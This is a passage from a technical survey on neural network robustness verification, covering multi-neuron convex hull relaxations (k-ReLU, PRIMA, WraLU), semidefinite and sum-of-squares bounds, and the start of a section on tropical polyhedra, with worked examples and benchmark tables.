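A linear program with the new inequalities for both neurons encloses the outputs in the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). Its area is 1.75, so the new inequalities remove three quarters of the hexagon's excess area over the hull. P1 still fails on this quadrilateral, because y1 − y2 can reach 0.5.

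The hull's advantage over the triangle can be much larger with more inputs. Suppose a neuron with no bias adds up n inputs, each in [−1, 1]. At a corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the pre-activation is 0. The triangle allows any output from 0 to n/2 at that corner, while the hull allows only the true output, 0, because a corner of the box is not an average of other points in the box.

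### Finding the inequality that matters

A verifier can't write down millions of inequalities per neuron, so it can instead solve a linear program with the ordinary triangles and then look for an inequality that the solution violates. At a given point, the tightest inequality comes from moving the inputs in decreasing order of tᵢ. Because the ReLU is convex, later moves have larger rises, and this order multiplies those rises by the smallest fractions.

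Suppose the program's solution in the running example has x = (0.5, −0.5) and y2 = 1.4. The fractions are 0.75 and 0.25, so x1 moves first, and the tightest inequality is y2 ≤ t1 + 2t2 = 1.25. Since 1.4 exceeds 1.25, the verifier adds this inequality to the program and solves again. Sorting the n inputs takes on the order of n log n steps, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also prove that the tightest inequality can be found in linear time.

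Two verifiers, OptC2V and FastC2V, use this search. OptC2V adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron to a linear program and repeats this three times for every bound. FastC2V uses back-substitution instead. It starts from DeepPoly's lines, computes a bound, reconstructs the point where the relaxed network reaches that bound, and replaces the upper line of any neuron whose hull excludes the point. It then substitutes backwards again and keeps the better bound.

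The tests used the first 1,000 test images for each of seven classifiers, excluding those the network misclassified. FastC2V verified more images than the full linear program with triangles on six of the seven. On a network with five hidden layers of 200 neurons, FastC2V verified 477 images at 25 seconds each, while the linear program verified 344 at 218 seconds each. Salman and colleagues' barrier doesn't apply to FastC2V, because their framework relaxes the activation function over the pre-activation alone.

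Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that Anderson and colleagues had already described the same hull as a linear program with an extra variable for each neuron. That formulation is equally tight, but it is unclear how to use it in back-substitution, which works only with the neurons' own values.

### Hulls over groups of neurons

The last excess in the running example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), disappears only if the verifier relaxes both neurons together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019), introduced a method for this called k-ReLU. It handles a layer in five steps:

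1. Divide the unstable neurons into groups of k.
2. For each group, use a cheaper verifier such as DeepPoly to bound every combination of the pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 inequalities, which form an octagon when k = 2.
3. Cut the resulting polytope into at most 2^k pieces, one for each on/off pattern of the group.
4. On each piece, set every neuron's output to its pre-activation or to 0, and compute the convex hull of all the pieces together. This hull has 2k dimensions, one for each pre-activation and one for each output.
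5. Add the hull's inequalities to the linear program for the network.

In the running example, the octagon around the pre-activations is exact. Cutting it along h1 = 0 and h2 = 0 leaves three pieces, with corners at (h1, h2) = (1, 1), (0, 2), (−1, 3), (−3, 1), (−2, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). At these points, y2 − y1 is 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Since it is never negative, y1 ≤ y2 holds on the whole hull, which proves P1. This inequality also defines one of the hull's faces.

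The hull also gives the best possible enclosure of the outputs. Dropping the pre-activation coordinates is a linear map, and a linear map sends the hull of a set to the hull of its image. The possible values of (y1, y2) therefore form exactly the triangle of area 1.5. A neuron in the next layer that computes max(0, y1 − y2) would now have an upper bound of 0 and need no relaxation. (In deeper networks, joint hulls of whole layers still don't make a verifier complete.)

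All of the gain comes from the bounds on combinations in step 2. With only the interval of each pre-activation, the set of possible pairs would be a box. The two neurons could then vary independently, so their joint hull would be the Cartesian product of their individual triangles.

Singh and colleagues combined k-ReLU with DeepPoly in a verifier called kPoly. They sent a box of slightly altered digit images through a network with 200 neurons per layer and measured the volume of the box around the network's ten outputs. The volume was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with a separate triangle for each neuron, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs of neurons and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. Based on the tenth root of the volume ratios, the output intervals were on average about 5 times narrower with pairs and 8 times narrower with groups of three than with separate triangles.

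On a small convolutional network, kPoly proved 20 of the first 100 images robust when it enclosed each neuron in a separate triangle, and 35 when it enclosed neurons in groups. This comparison best isolates the effect of grouping, because the rest of the verifier stayed the same. Across nine networks with up to 107,496 neurons, kPoly always proved at least as many images robust as DeepPoly, and usually far more. The gains were small on networks that training had made easy to verify. On the largest network, which was trained for robustness with Wong's method, kPoly proved 245 images robust and DeepPoly 243.

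Computing the convex hull in step 4 can take time exponential in the group size k, so kPoly computes exact hulls only for pairs and triples. For a group of five, it computes the hulls of the ten triples in the group and combines their inequalities.

### More groups with approximate hulls

k-ReLU puts each neuron in only one group, so it misses relations between neurons in different groups. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, let the groups overlap. This takes many more hulls, so they replaced the exact hull computation with a faster one that may return a slightly larger set.

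PRIMA adds the outputs of a group one at a time, which keeps most of the work in few dimensions. The paper's example has two pre-activations with |h1| + |h2| ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 1.2. PRIMA first cuts this set along h1 = 0, then cuts each half along h2 = 0. In the left half, where h1 ≤ 0, it sets y2 = h2 on the upper piece and y2 = 0 on the lower piece. The hull of the two pieces is only three-dimensional, and it includes the inequality

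y2 ≤ (2 + h1 + h2)/2.

At the point (−2, 0) this forces y2 to be 0, while the triangle relaxation of the second neuron would allow 0.75. The right half gives the mirror image, y2 ≤ (2 − h1 + h2)/2. PRIMA then sets y1 = 0 on the left half and y1 = h1 on the right half, and takes the hull of the two halves. Both inequalities merge into one that links the two neurons:

y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (h1 + h2)/2

PRIMA approximates the convex hull of two polytopes by intersecting their duals, since each corner of a polytope's dual corresponds to a face of the original. The standard method cuts one dual by the other's inequalities one after another, and each cut can multiply the number of corners. PRIMA applies all the cuts at once. It draws a line from each corner that satisfies the new inequalities to each corner that violates one, and keeps the first point where the line meets a cut.

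This can miss some corners of the intersection. Each missing corner of the dual corresponds to a missing inequality in the original. Leaving out an inequality can only enlarge the enclosure, so the result stays sound. PRIMA then swaps the two polytopes, repeats the process, and combines the corners from both runs. The method takes polynomial time and is exact for polytopes of up to three dimensions.

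Müller and colleagues compared approximate joint hulls with exact ones on about 400 groups of three neurons, all from verifying one digit image. Computing the approximate hulls was 200 times as fast on average and produced a quarter as many inequalities, and their volumes were only a few percent larger. Both kinds of joint hull had about a third of the volume obtained by enclosing each neuron separately in a triangle. Over 100 images, using approximate hulls instead of exact ones cut the total verification time by a factor of eight without changing the number of images verified.

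For a group of four neurons, computing the exact hull takes several minutes, while computing PRIMA's approximation takes less than 50 milliseconds. Even so, many groups of three worked better than fewer, larger groups, and all the reported experiments use groups of three.

The table compares these verifiers on networks used in several of the papers. The name 5 × 100, for example, means five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and the CIFAR-10 network is a small convolutional network. The ceiling is the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample. The last column gives the average seconds per image on the 8 × 200 network.

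| Verifier | 5 × 100 | 8 × 100 | 5 × 200 | 8 × 200 | CIFAR-10 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 182 | 292 | 259 | 359 | 6 |
| Triangles with linear programming | 201 | 223 | 344 | 307 | 373 | 2,825 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 269 | 477 | 392 | 390 | 57 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 384 | 601 | 528 | 398 | 3,451 |
| kPoly | 441 | 369 | 574 | 506 | 399 | 464 |
| PRIMA | 510 | 428 | 690 | 624 | 446 | 395 |
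| Ceiling | 842 | 820 | 901 | 911 | 482 | – |

The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. The counts don't isolate the effect of grouping either, because on the four fully connected networks kPoly and PRIMA, unlike OptC2V, also used an exact integer program to tighten the bounds in the second ReLU layer. Still, OptC2V roughly matches kPoly even though it never relaxes two neurons together. Much of the precision lost by relaxing each neuron with a separate triangle can evidently be recovered from that neuron's inputs.

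PRIMA also handles sigmoid and tanh. It cuts the curve into two parts and encloses each part between two straight lines. Computing an exact hull for three such neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA computes an approximate one in about 10 milliseconds. On eight networks with these functions, it verified between 14 and 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. On a tanh network with 100 neurons per layer, PRIMA verified 52 images and DeepPoly 18, but PRIMA took 183 seconds on average and DeepPoly 0.4.

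Müller and colleagues also tested a steering network with 107,032 neurons that takes camera images as input. When every pixel value could change by up to 2/255, the range of possible steering angles computed by PRIMA averaged 16.5 degrees, compared with 19.6 degrees for the GPU version of DeepPoly.

### Building upper faces from lower ones

*ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) presents WraLU, a method that avoids general hull computations. The lower faces of a joint ReLU hull are always yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ ≥ hᵢ, so WraLU only needs to compute the upper faces. It does this by tilting the inequalities that define the set of pre-activations.

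Suppose every pre-activation vector in the set satisfies a·h + c ≥ 0. WraLU strengthens this to

a·h + c ≥ βy1 or a·h + c ≥ β(y1 − h1),

with β as large as possible. It then tries to subtract a similar term for y2 from what is left, and so on through the group. Both y1 and y1 − h1 are convex functions of h, so subtracting a non-negative multiple of either from an affine function leaves a concave function. A concave function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner. WraLU therefore only has to check the corners of the original set, and the largest valid β is the smallest value of (a·h + c)/y1, or of (a·h + c)/(y1 − h1), over the corners where the denominator is not zero.

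In the running example, one of the inequalities for the pre-activations is 2 + h1 + h2 ≥ 0. The only corner with y1 > 0 is (1, 1), where the left side is 4, so β = 4 and the new inequality is 4y1 ≤ 2 + h1 + h2. This is the bound y1 ≤ (1 + x1)/2 again. Another inequality, 4 + h1 − h2 ≥ 0, can absorb a term for each neuron:

4 + h1 − h2 ≥ 4y1 + 4(y2 − h2)

This one links the two outputs, but WraLU still can't prove P1. It would have to tilt the inequality h2 − h1 ≥ 0. In WraLU's form, y1 ≤ y2 becomes h2 − h1 ≥ (y1 − h1) − (y2 − h2), which has a negative coefficient on (y2 − h2). WraLU only produces non-negative coefficients, because a negative one would break the concavity that makes checking the corners sufficient. Ma and colleagues give a triangular input set where the method misses two faces for the same reason.

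| Enclosure of the running example | Area | Bound on y1 − y2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles with linear programming | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Each neuron's hull over both inputs | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| WraLU | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Joint hull of both neurons | 1.5 | 0 |
| True output set | 1 | 0 |

The order in which WraLU adds the outputs can affect the result. A variant, WraLUX, runs the method in two opposite orders and keeps both sets of inequalities, but this makes no difference in the running example.

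Ma and colleagues used random sampling to estimate the volumes of hulls for random polytopes of pre-activations. The next table shows the averages for groups of three neurons, where 27 random inequalities and a bounding box define each polytope.

| Method | Volume relative to exact hull | Milliseconds | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 1 | 381 | 394 |
| WraLUX | 1.5 | 0.53 | 72 |
| WraLU | 2.1 | 0.36 | 39 |
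| PRIMA | 4.1 | 1.1 | 53 |
| Separate triangles | 15 | 0.04 | 9 |

For groups of four neurons, computing the exact convex hull took about ten minutes, while WraLU took less than a millisecond. WraLU also handled groups of eight within ten seconds.

The volume comparison puts PRIMA at a disadvantage because its hull method accepts only sets defined by sums and differences of the pre-activations, so each random polytope had to be enlarged to fit. Inside a verifier, the sets already have this form, and PRIMA's hulls were only a few percent larger than exact ones. WraLU's short lists of inequalities also depend on short inputs, because it returns roughly one inequality for each one it receives. Given 81 random inequalities instead of 27, WraLU returned 93 and PRIMA returned 52.

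When Ma and colleagues replaced PRIMA's original hull method with WraLU, PRIMA verified a similar number of images in as little as half the time. WraAct, a 2025 successor, extends the method to other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling. It first bounds the function with functions that have two linear pieces, like the ReLU, and then builds the faces for those.

### Which neurons to group

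A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, so a verifier has to choose which to enclose jointly. kPoly ranks the neurons by the area of their triangle relaxations and groups together those with the largest areas. PRIMA divides each layer into blocks of 10 to 100 neurons and picks groups within each block, limiting how many neurons any two groups share.

Ranking by area seems to help very little. In the test where kPoly proved 35 of 100 images with its usual groups, it proved 34 with random ones. One likely reason is that a triangle's area reflects only how much error a neuron has, not whether that error is related to another neuron's. If two neurons depend on entirely separate inputs, grouping them gains nothing, however large their triangles are.

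Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, choose which neurons to enclose jointly by their estimated effect on the network's output. They adapt a score that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into its on and off cases. For each unstable neuron, the method computes linear bounds on the output with the neuron fixed on and with it fixed off, then averages the widths of the resulting ranges. It picks the layer with the highest total score and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in that layer. The rest of the network keeps its single-neuron relaxations.

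The method fixes the directions of the new inequalities in advance, as a template polyhedron does, and optimises only their positions instead of computing a hull for the chosen neurons. Each direction combines the neurons' errors with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them non-zero. This gives 4 directions for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why the experiments stop at three. To tighten an inequality, the method computes its bound separately for every on/off pattern of the group and keeps the loosest, so the inequality holds for all the patterns. It then uses the new inequalities in linear programs to narrow the intervals of individual neurons, and can repeat the process up to ten times.

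Shmuel and Katz added this to Marabou, which normally computes bounds with DeepPoly and splits neurons when the bounds aren't enough to answer a question. They changed only the first round of bound computation, before any splitting. For comparison, they built a version that forms groups from nearly all the unstable neurons. The test set contained 344 robustness questions about six networks that classify digits, and each run had a limit of 14,100 seconds.

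| First round of bounds | Questions settled | Average seconds per settled question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 |
| Joint inequalities for selected neurons | 301 | 619 |
| Joint inequalities for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

Most of the improvement over DeepPoly came from one network, with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of zero. On that network, the number of questions settled rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. The average times cover only the questions each version settled, so they don't compare speed on the same questions. Plain DeepPoly was faster on dozens of easy questions, because Marabou could settle them without the extra inequalities.

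Selecting only a few neurons also loses some precision. On a network that combines ReLUs with multiplication and softmax, the version that used nearly all the neurons settled all 36 questions, compared with 29 for the selective version and 10 for DeepPoly. It averaged 6,485 seconds per question, while the selective version averaged 54 seconds on those it settled. On four of the six networks, the fuller version timed out on most or all of the questions.

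The comparison shows that selection is worthwhile when each joint inequality is slow to compute. It doesn't show that selection would outperform PRIMA or WraLU, because the version with nearly all the neurons was Shmuel and Katz's own and ran a separate optimisation for every inequality. PRIMA and WraLU can build the inequalities for a group of three neurons in about a millisecond, so leaving groups out saves them much less time. The linear programs that follow are a larger part of their computation, and a good selection would help mainly by keeping those programs small.

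## Semidefinite and sum-of-squares enclosures

Semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons of a layer at once, whereas joint polyhedral hulls link only the neurons within a small group. A verifier has to construct the faces of these hulls for each group, but semidefinite relaxations don't require it to list any faces, and their enclosures can have curved boundaries.

### From a ReLU to a matrix

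The method starts from a description of the ReLU given by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. A neuron with pre-activation s and output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y(y − s) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or s, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. An interval l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

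All these conditions are linear in the variables and their pairwise products, which the verifier collects in a matrix M. For one neuron, M has the rows (1, s, y), (s, s², sy) and (y, sy, y²). The verifier treats the entries as separate unknowns, so y(y − s) = 0 becomes a linear equation in the entries y² and sy.

A matrix M whose entries are the pairwise products xᵢxⱼ of real variables has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. It is also positive semidefinite, meaning that v·Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, but requiring rank one makes the set nonconvex. Dropping the rank requirement gives a semidefinite program (SDP), which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

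Dropping the rank-one condition replaces each scalar variable with a vector, because the entries of any positive semidefinite matrix are the dot products of some set of vectors. A unit vector e represents the constant 1, and a variable's value is the component of its vector along e. The rank-one condition keeps every vector on the line through e. When it is dropped, the vectors can have components orthogonal to e, so the matrix entry for x² can exceed the square of the value of x.

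### One neuron on its own

The equation y² = sy now says that the vector y is perpendicular to y − s. It therefore lies on a sphere that has the vector s as a diameter. The highest point of this sphere in direction e is half the sum of the value s and the length of its vector. The interval condition limits that length, which gives

y ≤ (s + √((l + u)s − lu)) / 2.

This curve joins the same two points, (l, 0) and (u, u), as the upper side of the triangle relaxation. It coincides with that side if l = −u. Otherwise it lies above the triangle and adds (u − |l|)²/12 to the enclosed area. The semidefinite relaxation of a single neuron is therefore never tighter than the triangle relaxation. For s in [−3, 1], the area is 1.83 instead of 1.5, and the largest output at s = 0 is 0.87 instead of 0.75.

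### How the matrix links two neurons

Raghunathan and colleagues compare the two relaxations on a pair of neurons, y1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and y2 = max(0, x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each in [−1, 1]. The true maximum of y1 + y2 is 2.

Each pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2], so the triangle relaxations give y1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and y2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. Therefore y1 + y2 is at most x1 + 2, which can reach 3.

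In the semidefinite relaxation, y1 + y2 is at most x1 plus half the total length of the two pre-activation vectors. These vectors are the sum and difference of two input vectors of length at most 1. By the parallelogram law, the squared lengths of the pre-activation vectors add up to at most 4, so their lengths add up to at most 2√2. Since x1 ≤ 1, this gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The triangle bound corresponds to both pre-activation vectors having length 2, which would make their squared lengths add up to 8.

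The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer of m neurons with d inputs in [−1, 1] and random weights of 1 or −1, and maximise the sum of its outputs. The triangle bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d = n, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound therefore grows at least in proportion to √n.

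The running example shows both a success and a failure:

| Quantity | Triangles | Semidefinite | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 + y2 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| y1 − y2 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0 |

The semidefinite relaxation doesn't prove P1 either. Adding the triangle inequalities doesn't help, because the worst point already satisfies them.

A further inequality uses the fact that both neurons apply the same function. The difference y1 − y2 always lies between 0 and h1 − h2, so

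(y1 − y2)(y1 − y2 − (h1 − h2)) ≤ 0.

DeepSDP, a verifier by Fazlyab and colleagues, includes inequalities of this kind for pairs of neurons. In the running example, this inequality lowers the bound on y1 − y2 to 0.5.

### When the relaxation is exact

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) proves that, for one neuron with one input, the relaxation gives the exact output range if the midpoint of the pre-activation interval is nonnegative. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the curve above shows that the largest output is exact whenever |l| ≤ 3u. On [−5, 1], which violates both conditions, the relaxation allows outputs up to 1.125. The paper extends the result to a layer over an input box if the weight matrix is diagonal. Each neuron then has its own input, so the problem splits into single neurons.

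*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) instead studies how to find, among inputs whose outputs lie within a distance ρ of a target, the one closest to a given input. For one neuron, the paper gives an exact criterion for when the semidefinite relaxation is tight. For example, if the target output is 1 and the given input is −1, the relaxation is loose precisely when 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1. For a whole layer, the relaxation is tight if ρ is small enough compared with the smallest target output and the layer's pre-activations at the given input are close enough to the target.

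The relaxation is usually no longer exact once a network has a second layer. Zhang illustrates this with ReLU(ReLU(x)), which is the same function as ReLU(x) but has a looser relaxation. For x in [−1, 1], the relaxation of a single ReLU allows outputs up to 0.5 at x = 0. Relaxing the second ReLU as well raises this limit to 0.65, or to 0.60 if the verifier also uses the interval [0, 1] for the first output. In Zhang's tests on a convolutional digit classifier, the relaxation was exact in 100% of cases for one layer and in none for two or more.

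Zhang counts a relaxation as exact only if its unique solution has rank one, which yields an optimal input as well as a bound. A weaker condition is enough for verification that requires only the bound. If two inputs are both worst cases, the average of their matrices is also optimal but generally has rank two. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) gives a network where the bound is exact although the solution does not have rank one, and recovers the optimal inputs from that solution.

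### Products of inequalities and sums of squares

Multiplying two valid inequalities gives another valid inequality, and a semidefinite relaxation can use it because the products are already entries of M. In the running example, y1 ≤ 1, y2 ≥ h2 and h2 − h1 = 2(1 + x2) ≥ 0. Multiplying the first by y2 and the others by y1 gives

y2 ≥ y1y2 ≥ y1h2 ≥ y1h1 = y1².

Finally, the ReLU equation implies that y1 − y2 ≤ y1 − y1², which is at most 0.25, so three products have halved the previous bound.

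Sum-of-squares relaxations extend this to polynomials of higher degree. To prove that c·y ≤ γ, the verifier looks for an identity

γ − c·y = σ₀ + Σ σᵢgᵢ + Σ τⱼqⱼ.

The constraints require each gᵢ to be non-negative and each qⱼ to be zero. The σ terms are sums of squares of polynomials, and the τⱼ can be any polynomials. Every term on the right is therefore non-negative for real network values, which proves the bound. A relaxation of order ω allows terms of degree up to 2ω, and order 1 corresponds to the basic semidefinite relaxation. If the problem is bounded and meets a mild condition, the bounds converge to the true maximum as ω increases.

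Finding the identity means solving a semidefinite program, because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals m·Qm, where m is the vector of monomials up to half the polynomial's degree and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix.

Order 2 repairs the weakness for single neurons. Let p = y/u and q = (y − s)/|l|, so that pq = 0. The upper side of the triangle is the inequality p + q ≤ 1, and it follows from

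1 − p − q = (1 − p − q)² + p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) + q(1 − q)² + q²(1 − q),

which holds once the terms containing pq have dropped out. The first term is a square. Each of the others is a square times one of the constraints y ≥ 0, s ≤ u, y ≥ s and s ≥ l, again up to multiples of pq.

Higher degrees also help with P1. The products above show that y1(y2 − y1) ≥ 0, so every term on the right of the following identity is non-negative:

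y2 − y1 + 4/27 = y1(2 − y1)(y2 − y1) + (1 − y1)²y2 + (y1 − 1/3)²(4/3 − y1).

This proves y1 − y2 ≤ 4/27, or about 0.15.

The difficulty is the size of the matrix, which for n variables has n + 1 rows at order 1 and (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 at order 2. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons needs 201 rows at order 1 and 20,301 at order 2. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) reduces the size by using the fact that each layer depends directly only on the one before. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) keeps the basic relaxation and repeatedly adds linear inequalities that exclude its false solutions. The relaxation gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

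### Exactness at order 2 when neurons share few inputs

The convergence theorem doesn't say which order is enough. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations*, give conditions under which order 2 is exact for one ReLU layer over an input box. They first replace every stable neuron by zero or by its affine map. They then draw a graph with one vertex per unstable neuron and an edge between any two neurons that share an input. The theorem assumes the following:

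- The graph is a matching, so each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other.
- Two connected neurons depend on their shared inputs through a single weighted sum, up to scaling.
- Whatever value the shared inputs take, each neuron's private inputs can still turn it on or off.
- Each neuron without a partner meets one of the known conditions for single neurons.
- For each connected pair, the objective depends on the inputs only through the shared sum and the two private sums.

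The graph determines how the problem splits into blocks, each a pair of neurons or a single neuron. The blocks share no variables, so the verifier can bound each one separately and add the results. The matrices also stay small, because each covers only one block's variables.

The proof then reduces to a single pair of neurons. Let t be the shared sum, rescaled to [−1, 1]. When t is fixed, the two neurons vary independently, and the hull of their joint graph is the product of two triangles. Azuma and colleagues show that the hull over all t is the convex hull of the two products at t = −1 and t = 1. Taking each neuron's own hull and requiring both to use the same t gives the same set. By Farkas' lemma, any linear bound on the pair is then a non-negative combination of inequalities that each involve only one neuron. Order-2 certificates for these inequalities add up to a certificate for the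 pair, and the certificates of all the blocks add up to one for the layer.

The 2026 proof takes the single-neuron certificates from the authors' earlier work. But for input boxes, the April 2025 version of that work covers only bounds on the outputs of single-input neurons. The new proof needs every inequality of a hull with two inputs, t and the private sum. The identity for p and q supplies the missing inequality for one input, but the two-input case needs a separate argument.

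The paper's example has four inputs in [−1, 1] and the neurons

y1 = max(0, x1/2 + x2),  y2 = max(0, −x1/2 + x3),  y3 = max(0, x4),  y4 = max(0, x2 + 2).

The first two neurons share the input x1, the third is not paired with another neuron, and the fourth is always active. The true maximum of y1 + 2y2 − y3 + y4 is 6.5, but relaxing each neuron separately with a triangle gives an upper bound of 7. A solver found an order-2 certificate for the first two neurons with an error of about 10⁻⁸, and adding the bound y3 ≥ 0 gives 6.5 for the whole layer.

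A linear program that uses each neuron's hull over all its inputs also gives 6.5. The description of the pair's hull implies that the two bounds agree whenever the theorem's conditions hold, because no inequality has to contain both outputs. The theorem gives conditions under which a sum-of-squares relaxation is exact, but it doesn't identify networks where one is necessary. It also excludes fully connected layers with two or more unstable neurons, because those neurons have no private inputs. The running example fails the conditions for this reason and because its neurons use two different combinations of the shared inputs. Azuma and colleagues leave open the cases where a neuron shares inputs with several others, where the graph has cycles, and where two neurons share more than one combination.

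### Cost and gain on real networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the basic semidefinite relaxation on 1,000 digit images, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. On a four-layer network trained on attacked images, the relaxation failed to verify 18% of the images, while the linear program with triangle constraints failed to verify all of them. An attack succeeded on 9%. Both relaxations used plain interval bounds for the hidden neurons, which weakens the triangle constraints. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program about 5.

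Bound propagation later became competitive with semidefinite relaxations. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a 2021 method that combines bound propagation with splitting, and reports that the method was faster and achieved higher certified accuracy than semidefinite relaxations on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

More recent semidefinite verifiers replace the single large matrix with one matrix for each pair of consecutive layers and require the overlapping entries to agree. They also add triangle inequalities and products of inequalities. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) also checks all the wrong labels in one program. Each wrong label j gets a variable βⱼ that is 1 for the strongest competitor and 0 for the others, and the program relaxes these variables too. The method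 also removes stable neurons, which loosens the constraints between non-adjacent layers.

The table gives their results on two digit classifiers, named by their number of layers and neurons per layer, and on a classifier for the 100 labels of CIFAR-100. The networks classified 96, 100 and 139 of the test images correctly. Times are average seconds per image on a 64-core machine.

| Method | 9 × 100 proved | Seconds | 9 × 200 proved | Seconds | CIFAR-100 proved | Seconds |
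|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix (2018) | – | 6,717 | – | 48,817 | – | – |
| Layer pairs, triangles | 41 | 559 | 56 | 906 | – | 72,136 |
| The same with 10% of products | 41 | 3,699 | 56 | 12,184 | – | 92,776 |
| All labels at once | 25 | 5,896 | 71 | 5,054 | 121 | 2,091 |

The single-matrix times come from 30 images, and the two longest CIFAR-100 times come from one image each. Adding a tenth of the products made the layer-pair method 7 to 13 times slower and verified no more images. The combined program could include more of the products, 60% on the 9 × 200 network, and verified 15 more images there. On the smaller network it was slower and weaker. Its clearest advantage is on CIFAR-100, where the other methods may have to solve 99 programs per image, but the allowed change there was only 0.001 and the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly.

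PRIMA, which uses joint polyhedral hulls, took 395 seconds per image on the 8 × 200 network, but this comparison is rough because the weights and machine were different.

Full semidefinite verifiers are practical only up to about 10,000 neurons, according to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), because their running time grows roughly with the cube of the network's size. SDP-CROWN instead uses semidefinite duality to derive a tighter linear bound, which it passes through α-CROWN. It applies to inputs in a ball, where the squared changes to the input sum to at most ρ², rather than in a box.

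Suppose a verifier wants a bound c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + b over a ball of radius ρ centred at zero. Let φᵢ be the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ and 0. Enclosing the ball in a box gives b = −ρ Σ|φᵢ|, because every coordinate can then change by ρ at once. The new bound, b = −ρ√(Σφᵢ²), can be smaller in magnitude by a factor of √n for n neurons and needs only one extra parameter per layer.

On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, this raised the share of images proved robust from 2.5% with α-CROWN to 63.5%, at 73 seconds per image. Multiplying bounds on how much each layer can stretch distances already reached 47.5% in negligible time, so much of the improvement comes from accounting for the shape of the ball. For ReLUs applied directly to a box, the coordinates vary independently, and the first formula for b is already exact.

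## Tropical polyhedra and the enclosure of one layer

A single convex enclosure can't match the graph of an unstable ReLU exactly, because taking the maximum of two numbers is not a linear operation. The ReLU is linear in max-plus algebra, where the maximum replaces addition. Goubault and colleagues therefore enclose the outputs of a layer in tropical polyhedra, the polyhedra of this algebra.

### Max-plus arithmetic

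Max-plus algebra, also called tropical algebra, replaces addition by the maximum and multiplication by ordinary addition. With the symbols ⊕ and ⊗ for the two new operations,

2 ⊕ 3 = max(2, 3) = 3 and 2 ⊗ 3 = 2 + 3 = 5.

Most of the usual laws of arithmetic still hold. For example, 2 ⊗ (3 ⊕ 1) equals 5, and so does (2 ⊗ 3) ⊕ (2 ⊗ 1), which is the maximum of 5 and 3. Tropical multiplication by 0 changes nothing, and neither does tropical addition of −∞. The tropical product of a copies of x is ax, so ordinary multiples are tropical powers. However, tropical addition has no inverse, because no number x makes max(3, x) equal to −∞.

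The ReLU of h is h ⊕ 0, the tropical sum of h and the constant 0. The pre-activation x1 − x2 − 1, however, is the tropical product of x1, the inverse of x2 and the constant −1, so it is not linear in tropical arithmetic, just as a product of variables is not linear in ordinary arithmetic.

### Tropical segments and hulls

An ordinary line segment consists of the weighted averages of its two endpoints. The tropical segment between a and b consists of the points

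max(λ + a, μ + b) with max(λ, μ) = 0,

where the maximum acts on each coordinate separately. Neither weight is positive, at least one is 0, and a weight of −∞ removes its endpoint from the maximum.

Let a = (−3, −1) and b = (−1, 3). With λ = 0, the points of the segment are (max(−3, μ − 1), max(−1, μ + 3)). For μ up to −4, the point is a. As μ rises from −4 to −2, the point moves straight up to (−3, 1). From −2 to 0, both coordinates grow together, and the point moves diagonally to b. In the plane, every tropical segment is made of horizontal, vertical and rising diagonal pieces.

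A set is tropically convex if it contains the tropical segment between any two of its points. Like an ordinary polyhedron, a tropical polyhedron has two descriptions. One is a finite list of inequalities of the form

max(a₁ + x₁, …, aₙ + xₙ, c) ≤ max(b₁ + x₁, …, bₙ + xₙ, d).

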